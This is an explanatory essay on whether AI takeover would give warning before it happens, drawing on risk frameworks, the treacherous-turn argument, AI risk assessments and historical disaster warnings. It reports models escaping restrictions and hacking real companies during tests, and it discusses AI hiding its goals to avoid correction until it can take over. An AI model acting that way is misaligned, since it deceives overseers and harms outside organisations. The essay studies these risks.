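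*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If each generation takes six months to build, the wait reduces the number of generations per year by about 7 percent. If AI cut the building time to two weeks, the wait would halve the number, and however fast building became, there could be no more than 26 generations a year. The rule has little effect now and slows progress most when progress is fastest, without anyone having to detect the acceleration. But two weeks is a short time to find a hidden flaw in a model.

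### Three layers of defence

Moving limits are still meant to prevent the catastrophe, and prevention can fail. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Turchin's Plans A and B follow a similar order, but *Defence in Depth* also explains how to divide effort between the layers.

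"Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" expresses the probability of extinction from a given danger as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. If c is 10 percent, g is 50 percent and e is 20 percent, p is 1 percent. Cutting c by five percentage points would then halve p, while cutting g by five points would reduce p by only a tenth. Because halving any of the three probabilities halves p, people should ask which one they can halve most easily.

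Halving a probability close to 100 percent is usually hard. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, and people can do little to prevent that after the impact. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

When all three layers can be improved, a large enough budget should cover all of them, because the first improvements to each layer are the cheapest. Suppose the first billion dollars spent on any layer halves its chance of failure, the second billion reduces what remains by a quarter, and the third by an eighth. Spending all three billion on one layer leaves 33 percent of the original risk, whereas spending one billion on each leaves 12.5 percent. A small budget may still be best concentrated on the layer with the cheapest improvements.

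AI takeover doesn't fit this even division very well. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an AI that deliberately kills people as an "agency risk", in which somebody or something is trying to reach everyone. Such an AI could anticipate the survivors' plans, so e might be close to 100 percent. By the reasoning they apply to asteroids, most of the effort should go into prevention and early response.

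The later probabilities also depend on how the earlier layers failed. An AI that got past prevention by deceiving its developers is more likely than most to deceive the people responding to it. The formula allows for this, because g and e are probabilities given that the earlier layers have failed. But an estimate of e based on how well shelters would work after a volcanic eruption would be far too optimistic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider only extinction, so a takeover that left people alive but powerless would not count in e.

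Some weaknesses affect every layer of defence at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted extra traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. In the same way, a regional war that could never cause extinction by itself might prevent governments from cooperating against an extinction threat.

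### Vulnerability and exposure

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) is mainly about weaknesses of this kind. It uses a formula from disaster research in which risk is the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. An earthquake is a hazard, buildings that would collapse in it are a vulnerability, and their location in an earthquake zone is an exposure. Builders can't stop earthquakes, but they can reduce the risk by making buildings stronger or building elsewhere.

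Liu and colleagues divide vulnerabilities by how they arise.

| Vulnerability | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Simply being alive in this universe | People need a nearly constant supply of food, water and air |
| Passive | Nobody has built a defence | The world has no warning system for supervolcanoes |
| Active | People built something with a weakness in it | Much of the world depends on a few nearly uniform staple crops |
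| Intended | Someone keeps the weakness on purpose | A country keeps missiles ready to launch on a warning from fallible sensors |

In the last example, the warning system itself creates a danger of accidental nuclear war. Adding monitoring to other defences is therefore not always safe, especially when the monitoring is connected to a drastic response.

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers concentrate too much on spectacular hazards, even though civilisations have often collapsed slowly as several ordinary problems combined. They also worry that a simple technical fix might give politicians an excuse to ignore harder problems. They say AI could damage international cooperation through unemployment, propaganda and automated cyberattacks, even if no AI ever tried to take control.

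Their formula also applies to AI takeover. The hazard is a capable system with the wrong goals. Vulnerabilities include insecure software and officials who are easy to deceive, and exposure includes the AI's access to laboratories, power grids and other computers. A government can reduce vulnerability and exposure without knowing whether any particular model is misaligned, so this work can start before there is any warning.

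Liu and colleagues make an exception for hazards so overwhelming that resistance hardly matters, such as a physics experiment that makes the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. The disagreement about how to prevent AI takeover is largely about whether a superintelligent AI is one of these hazards.

### Resilience instead of bans

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it doesn't. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world because people and organisations adapted slowly. In their view, a model, however capable, gains power only when people connect it to something important, and they can restrict, check or withdraw that connection.

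They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Such policies become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. Nonproliferation also leaves the world dependent on a few companies and models, so one flaw could affect nearly everyone. If the policy assumes that nobody else has a dangerous model, society may be badly prepared when somebody gets one.

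Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen defences wherever an attack could do harm. A model that writes an email has no way to detect whether the sender means to use it for fraud, but an email provider can look for suspicious links and senders. Their version of resilience includes recovery after a disaster, but also incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government, and the use of AI to find software flaws before attackers do. Many of these measures would be worth having even if their view of AI were wrong.

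One objection is that resilience can't help people recover from a takeover, which is by definition irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people might remain alive and prosperous after permanently losing their influence over civilisation's future. Hospitals and food stockpiles would keep people alive but wouldn't restore that influence.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a takeover is unlikely to be the first serious failure. In a well-known story, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make as many as possible. They argue that a system that interpreted orders so badly would also fail at much smaller tasks, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. They regard deception as an important engineering problem, which developers can address with testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They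 don't claim to have ruled out catastrophe, but they think drastic restrictions based on such an uncertain danger could make other risks worse.

The paperclip example is convincing about systems that misunderstand their instructions, but less so about a system that understands them well and follows them until it has a good opportunity to do something else. The argument also depends on people deciding when an AI gets access to something important. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had released it. People recovered, which is evidence for resilience, but the model had bypassed the step where they were supposed to decide. AI companies can also put a new model to work on their own research immediately, even if hospitals and banks adopt it slowly.

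Having many developers is safer if defenders can contain a system that goes wrong, because additional developers provide more tools for defence and make the world less dependent on any one model. Otherwise, each additional developer adds to the chance of disaster, and small risks add up across developers as they do over the years.

Resilience can still help against takeover if it works before the point of no return. A country that can run its power grid without AI, replace one supplier with another and take decisions back from automated systems has more time to reverse a mistake. In Kokotajlo's scenario where AI earns too much money for anyone to slow it down, these arrangements might keep a slowdown realistic for longer. They would be much less useful against a system that hid its intentions until it could defeat every defence at once.

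## Whether the danger would show before it is too late

If-then commitments, adaptive plans and early responses all need a usable sign of AI takeover before the point of no return. Some of the people most worried about takeover expect no such sign, while some of their critics expect years of visible failures first. Until recently both sides argued mostly from analogy. In 2026 AI systems broke into real companies' computers, and developers and outside testers published many more measurements. Dangerous intentions may not show at all, but the results suggest that dangerous abilities do show beforehand, though with less notice than many responses need.

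### Why there might be no warning shot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that "superintelligences don't give warning shots." An AI able to kill everyone would plan better than the people trying to stop it, so it would not make a clumsy attempt that they could shut down. Any visible disaster would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

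People might draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. AI companies could say that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, the companies could add that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick. Both arguments respond to the disaster that happened, but acting on them would bring superintelligence closer.

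Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the visible harm an AI does grows in proportion to its ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon.

Even an early sign is of little use if nobody can interpret it. In 1967, a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad but didn't know that mercury was the poison. When a model misbehaves, they say, developers train it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong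 inside it.

The alchemist comparison is a little too harsh, since Kaplan can at least partly explain some of Anthropic's recent incidents, with evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to them. The claim about superintelligence is close to true by definition, because Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't call an AI superintelligent if people could easily catch and stop it. That claim leaves open how long developers will work with systems that are dangerous but still beatable, and what they could learn from them.

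### The treacherous turn

Even those systems might look safe if they hid their goals to avoid correction. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system becomes too strong to stop and drops the pretence.

Bostrom imagines a period in which driverless vehicles and military drones cause accidents, and developers find that smarter systems cause fewer. People would reasonably conclude that making AI smarter makes it safer. Every system they had observed would support this conclusion, but it would not hold for the first misaligned system powerful enough to take over.

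Passing a test is evidence of good intentions only if a misaligned system would probably have failed it. Suppose developers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model does not recognise the test and fails 90 percent of the time, a pass reduces the probability of misalignment to about 1 percent. If it recognises the test and fails only 10 percent of the time, the probability falls only to about 9 percent. A hundred more tests of the same kind may not help much, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

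A treacherous turn is hard to carry out, though. The system needs goals that extend beyond its current task, and it has to know when people are watching. All of its copies must pretend to be cooperative, and it must judge correctly when it is strong enough to drop the pretence. If models acquire these skills gradually, some will try to deceive people before they are good at it, and the lead time is the period between those early attempts and competent deception.

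Developers could also shorten that period by accident. If they train a model every time they catch it in a lie, they may end up with a model that no longer lies or one that lies more skilfully. Both could produce the same test results.

### A climb to Armageddon

A stranger argument is that safety work itself might hide the danger. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her fall now, when she would only break a few bones.

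Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen. A failure here is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

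It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle. Anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to say which premise is false.

They defend the first premise by pointing out that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas a powerful system can do great harm almost at random. Even if AI became equally good at protecting people and harming them, the balance would fluctuate, and one moment when harm had the advantage might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

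These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually if developers keep building more powerful systems, but they don't show that developers must keep building them. A cap on computing power would hold developers back, and Cappelen and colleagues allow that their argument might support bans on some research or restrictions on hardware. The argument counts mainly against measures that make people comfortable about going further.

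The second premise also has a limit, which Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If there is a maximum to the damage, the argument applies only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall might kill her. Once AI can cause human extinction, a later failure is hardly worse than an earlier one, and a delay gives people more years to live and more time to find a solution. They reply that there may be no maximum, since an AI could do worse things than kill everyone.

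More seriously, the argument compares only first failures. After a small disaster, developers would still have their chips, their methods and most of their models, so they could resume close to where they stopped. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if withholding chalk is right for one climb, it is right for every climb, but this assumes that each climb starts from the ground.

Suppose that without a safety measure, an early failure kills a million people, after which the world gives up dangerous AI with probability s. If it doesn't, a later failure kills all eight billion. With the measure, there is no early failure, and the measure prevents the later one with probability q. The expected number of deaths is then:

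- without the measure, 1 million + (1 − s) × 8 billion
- with the measure, (1 − q) × 8 billion

The measure saves lives on average whenever q is greater than s − 0.000125. In practice, people should use it unless a disaster is more likely to make the world stop than the measure is to work.

So the anti-safety argument needs warning shots to be very effective, and Cappelen and colleagues give little reason to think they are. In their climbing analogy for AI development, they call it "somewhat naive" to hope that a large failure would end all climbing when a milder one wouldn't. If a large disaster probably wouldn't stop AI development, a small one is even less likely to.

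The argument is right that a safety measure that removes the symptoms of misalignment but leaves the cause also removes a warning. An AI that seems safe may also attract more investment, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. But developers can find out how a model fails without letting 10,000 people die. They can study its failures in tests, keep records of them, and avoid treating good behaviour after retraining as proof that they have fixed the cause.

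### Many imperfect systems

Writers who expect more warning think the world will have a lot of experience with flawed AI before any system can take over. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists disruptions that could come first, including job losses, deepfake scams, autonomous weapons and bioterrorism. These could increase public alarm and lead governments to act.

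In the book, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Sable's developers do no real safety testing. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects that an AI caused the plague. Kraus finds this implausible in a world where AI is already that capable. People could have caught Sable at each obstacle it overcomes, for example by tightening security around its weights or using cheaper AI models to monitor its messages.

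Kraus also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown a sharp divide between AI that is weak enough to study safely and AI that is strong enough to take over. Without one, developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. The comparison is fair for a system that is waiting for a chance to take over, because its situation changes once it is strong enough to succeed. For ordinary faults, such as misreading an instruction, tests on a slightly weaker model are much more informative.

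Whether people would see failed takeover attempts before a successful one depends a lot on how patient misaligned systems are. If each system acts as soon as it has a 5 percent chance of success, the first attempt has a 95 percent chance of failing, and there is an 86 percent chance that the first three all fail. If each waits until it has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of seeing even one failure before the first success is only 20 percent.

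Bostrom's treacherous turn depends on the system being patient, but waiting makes sense only if the system's chances will improve. A model whose developer will replace it in a few months, perhaps with one that has different goals, may not get a better chance. Frequent replacement therefore makes early, clumsy takeover attempts more likely. But an impatient system might instead start with small steps that look like ordinary mistakes.

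AI systems have already failed in visible ways. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began to escape their restrictions inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. A similar failure occurred when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

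These incidents are strong evidence against the idea that AI would show no alarming behaviour before it could take over. They are much weaker evidence against the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who always expected less capable systems to misbehave. Catching one AI cheating on a hacking exercise does little to help predict what an AI that never gets caught would do.

Even an obvious failure may take months to find. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then ran an automatic scan of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million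 it flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so the break-ins are weaker evidence of bad intentions than they might seem. But they are good evidence that detection can be slow, because they went unnoticed for seven months that could otherwise have been used to respond.

### What safety assessments can rule out

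Developers also try to estimate how likely their models are to cause a catastrophe, rather than only waiting for incidents. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers models up to mid-July, rated it low.

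METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) said the August rating was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The reviewers put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

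This is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it gives almost no advance warning. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, that reassurance ends when a more capable model arrives. And if the methods might produce a low rating even when the risk is high, another low rating next year would be weak evidence that the new model is safe. Anthropic lists several ways its assessment could be wrong, including sudden changes in abilities or tendencies as models grow.

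A developer can also pass a threshold without knowing it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk of this kind, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published that view on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date the assessment applied to.

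More data would not necessarily have settled the matter. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Outsiders have less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

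Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and that researchers can't easily tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on alignment tests. She considers it hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce systems able to overpower governments. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence instead of mainly checking AI companies' claims.

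Monitoring models while they work could make up for some of these gaps, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models are becoming harder to oversee.

### How fast abilities can change

Most thresholds are based on abilities, and measuring these gives useful notice only if they change slowly enough.

Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which suggests that the danger may not show before it is too late. If a government had chosen a threshold in January and predicted from the previous trend that models would reach it in five years, they would have reached it by autumn.

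A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests a less dramatic explanation for the jump in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the jump is mostly OpenAI catching up, and the rate may fall again.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two general indexes of AI ability show no matching break in 2026. To explain the difference, METR's researchers offer the hypothesis that models may vary in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs. The research group Epoch AI, which produces one of the indexes, had found an earlier and smaller acceleration, with the best score rising nearly twice as fast from April 2024 as in the previous two years.

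It is therefore too early to say that AI in general is improving seven times as fast. But gw's explanation also implies that progress can build up unused for two years and then arrive within months, so a planner who watched only the trend would have had no warning.

Cybersecurity provides a clearer example. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, spending five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) give the results for three OpenAI models.

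| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. They still had to find their own way through the network, and they built or repaired tools as they went.

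There were no intermediate scores, which is worrying for anyone hoping to use a threshold with a safety margin. A developer that planned to start work when a model succeeded in, say, a fifth of its attempts would have seen the success rate go from zero to 100% between one model and the next.

The underlying skills may have improved more gradually. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compared the same two models on short tests of individual skills. Average success at network attacks rose from 94 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Success at finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85 to 100 percent, while success at evading detection barely changed, from 51 to 52 percent.

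Small gains like these can produce a sudden change in performance on a long task. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and each must work on the first try.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because real attackers can retry many steps. But they show how a model can go from almost certain failure to probable success while its separate skills seem to improve only modestly. A takeover would also require many steps, which gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI with only some of the abilities it would need might not cause smaller disasters first.

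The same arithmetic suggests that testers would get more notice if they measured each step of an attack instead of waiting for a model to complete a whole one, because the steps become reliable before the whole attack works. They would then have to estimate how the steps combine, and they could easily get that wrong. For example, Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, although the same model beat AISI's well-secured network every time. The targets were different, but a government acting on one result might have reached the opposite conclusion to a government acting on the other.

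The tests did give some notice. OpenAI's first warning about Astra came nearly four weeks before the release, enough time to add safeguards that the company already largely knew how to build. That time would not have been enough for slower measures, such as the two-year registration of smaller chip clusters under MIRI's draft agreement. Governments that waited for a warning like Astra's before starting such measures would finish long after newer models had been released.

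## Whether people act on warnings: disasters and experiments

A warning that comes early enough is still useless if the people who receive it do nothing. Nobody knows how governments would respond to clear evidence of an approaching AI takeover. But people have received warnings about asteroids, a volcano, nuclear missiles and a pandemic, and researchers have staged small emergencies to see who reacts. In these cases, good evidence often wasn't enough to make people act. People responded best when they had decided beforehand what to do and doing it required little sacrifice.

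### Asteroids

Asteroids are the best case for warnings. In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark scars, some as large as the Earth. In 1998, NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. Astronomers have now found about 95 percent of them, and none has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years.

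The search is less complete for smaller objects. Astronomers have found fewer than half of the asteroids over 140 metres, which could devastate a region. Nobody detected the 20-metre object before it exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 and injured about 1,500 people. Anders Sandberg, a researcher interviewed in Prospect's *How to save humanity from extinction* (2023), is also slightly worried about comets that take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, because astronomers might not see one until it was too late.

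Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to destroy much of a city, and it might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, had agreed beforehand to send a notice about any object over 10 metres with more than a 1 percent chance of impact, and it did so on January 29, 2025. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on February 18, and within a week it had fallen below 0.01 percent.

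Such estimates often rise before they fall. At first, astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a stretch of space that includes the Earth. Suppose, for illustration, that the stretch is 1.3 million kilometres long. The Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, so it takes up 1 percent of the stretch. Better measurements might shorten the stretch to 410,000 kilometres with the Earth still inside, which raises the chance of impact to 3.1 percent. The next measurements may then leave the Earth outside, so the chance falls. This is how the estimate could rise for three weeks even though the asteroid was always going to miss.

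This false alarm took up little more than telescope time. The possible collision was almost eight years away, and the agreed response to a small chance of impact was to look more carefully.

NASA had also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. On September 26, 2022, it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless 160-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes. NASA's minimum for success was 73 seconds. But a small push needs time to work. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second moves it less than 1,000 kilometres off course after one year, but about 9,500 kilometres after ten years, which is more than the Earth's radius.

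All four functions of a warning system have worked for asteroids, as far as anyone has tested them. However, NASA began the search and flew DART without waiting to find a threatening asteroid, which is what a defender of fixed plans would advise. Asteroids are also an unusually easy problem, because they follow well-understood physical laws and can't deceive observers, and no company profits from making an impact more likely.

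### Nevado del Ruiz

On the night of November 13, 1985, an eruption of the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz melted part of its ice cap. Mud and water ran down the valleys and buried the town of Armero about two and a half hours later. About 23,000 people died.

Scientists had known this could happen. Mudflows from the volcano had killed people in 1595 and 1845, and Armero was built on the deposits of the 1845 mudflow. The volcano had shown signs of unrest for a year, and in October 1985 Colombian scientists produced a hazard map that showed Armero in the path of a mudflow. Some members of Colombia's Congress accused scientists and civil defence officials of scaremongering. A week before the eruption, guerrillas seized the Palace of Justice in Bogotá, which left the government little attention to give the volcano.

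Ash began to fall on Armero that afternoon. Officials discussed an evacuation, but residents heard on the radio and from the church that they should stay calm and remain indoors. Many of them could have walked to higher ground after the eruption, before the mudflow reached the town.

The risk was understood, and monitoring, though thin, was good enough, but communication and response failed. The volcanologist Barry Voight, who later reconstructed the events, concluded that the authorities waited until the last possible minute because they were unwilling to accept the economic losses and political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

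That was a very bad trade-off. Suppose evacuating the town for a night would have caused ten deaths in accidents but saved 20,000 people if a mudflow came. By the rule for evacuating a coast, it was worthwhile if the probability of a mudflow was above one in two thousand. But an official who ordered it would have been blamed for a false alarm almost every time, and the people it protected would never have known that it had protected them.

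Others did learn from Armero. In 1986 the US Geological Survey helped set up a team that assists other countries when a volcano shows signs of erupting. At Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, Philippine and American scientists used a five-level alert scale and showed officials a film of what eruptions can do. The authorities widened the evacuation zone as the danger grew, and tens of thousands of people had left before the largest eruption, on June 15. The Geological Survey estimates that the forecast saved at least 5,000 lives. Bostrom says an existential catastrophe rules out learning from disaster in this way. A smaller AI disaster might still allow it, though.

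### False alarms of nuclear attack

People can also respond too readily to warnings. On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training scenario into the live warning system. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighter planes took off. The president's emergency command plane also took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

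The Soviet Union had its own false alarm just after midnight on September 26, 1983. According to Prospect, a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more to the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. Soviet doctrine called for an immediate counter-attack. Petrov thought the warning had about a 50-50 chance of being real, but he told his commanders it was false. People had already questioned the system's reliability, and the Soviet military expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off a cloud.

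Petrov's 50-50 estimate that the attack was real was probably much too high. If there was a one in 10,000 chance of an American attack that night, and the satellites raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000, an alarm would mean about a 9 percent chance of a real attack. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few missiles as the satellites reported, the chance would fall to about 0.1 percent.

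Even a 50 percent chance that the attack was real would have been a poor reason to launch. A counter-attack can't stop missiles that are already in the air, so it would have saved few Soviet lives. If the alarm was false, a counter-attack would have started a nuclear war, which the doctrine was meant to prevent by deterring the United States with the promise of retaliation.

In both cases monitoring failed and communication worked, and people were saved because somebody checked or doubted the warning before acting. The standard list of four functions doesn't include this step. Advocates of if-then commitments want responses that leave little room for argument. That is sensible only for responses people can undo, such as pausing a training run, and not for bombing a data centre.

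### Covid-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared Covid-19 an international emergency, its highest formal alarm at the time, on January 30, 2020. It then knew of about 100 cases and no deaths outside China. Most governments did little until March, and an independent review panel called February a lost month. If infections double every three days, a government that waits a month faces about a thousand times as many. Prospect reports that, by the WHO's count, the virus directly killed seven million people.

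In August 2025, despite the Covid-19 pandemic, gain-of-function research was continuing largely without restriction worldwide, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. In this research, scientists make viruses deadlier or more contagious in order to study them, and biosecurity experts had worried about leaks for years. Nobody has established whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, think the mere possibility should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, especially since few researchers perform them. They suspect that a ban has become harder to achieve because the question is now political.

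Someone who thinks the research is valuable won't count the lack of a ban as a failure, but governments were also slow to adopt less disputed measures. Members of the World Health Organization took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left the rules for sharing virus samples and vaccines to later negotiations.

The record is better for response than for prevention. Companies had vaccines in use within a year of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public. Some governments had learned from smaller outbreaks. Taiwan, which suffered badly from SARS in 2003, had built a command centre for epidemics and began checking passengers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019. South Korea had changed its rules on emergency tests after a MERS outbreak in 2015 and was testing on a large scale by February 2020. A warning shot seems to help most when it affects the people who will have to decide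 next time, and when they set up a permanent institution before they forget the lesson.

A shock can also produce a strong response aimed at the wrong target. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some American officials already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. By the same reasoning, a small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in several governments had already prepared one.

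### The smoke-filled room

Officials at Armero and in February 2020 had reasons to wait besides money. Psychologists have studied one of them, the effect of seeing other people stay calm.

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked students to fill in questionnaires, then let white smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors told to ignore it. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported it, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

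If people in groups of three had been as likely to report the smoke as people alone were, at least one person would have reported it in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38 percent. The students who stayed told the experimenters that they hadn't thought it was a fire, and suggested steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog. Two of them, in different groups, thought it was a gas meant to make them answer truthfully. Nearly all said that they had paid little attention to the others in the room.

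Later research supports the basic finding but also shows its limits. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined studies from five decades and found that people are generally less likely to help when others are present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) describes a study of security-camera footage of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander helped in nine out of ten conflicts, and usually three or four did.

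A street fight is easy to recognize, but smoke from a vent might be steam. Evidence about AI is ambiguous in the same way as the smoke, because a model that deceives its testers may be scheming, following a badly written instruction or repeating something from its training data. One cautious company also can't stop the others, whereas one helpful bystander may be enough to stop a fight.

### Fire alarms for AI

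Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He predicted that no development in AI would do the same. Each sign would remain open to dispute, and people would keep waiting for a clearer one until the end.

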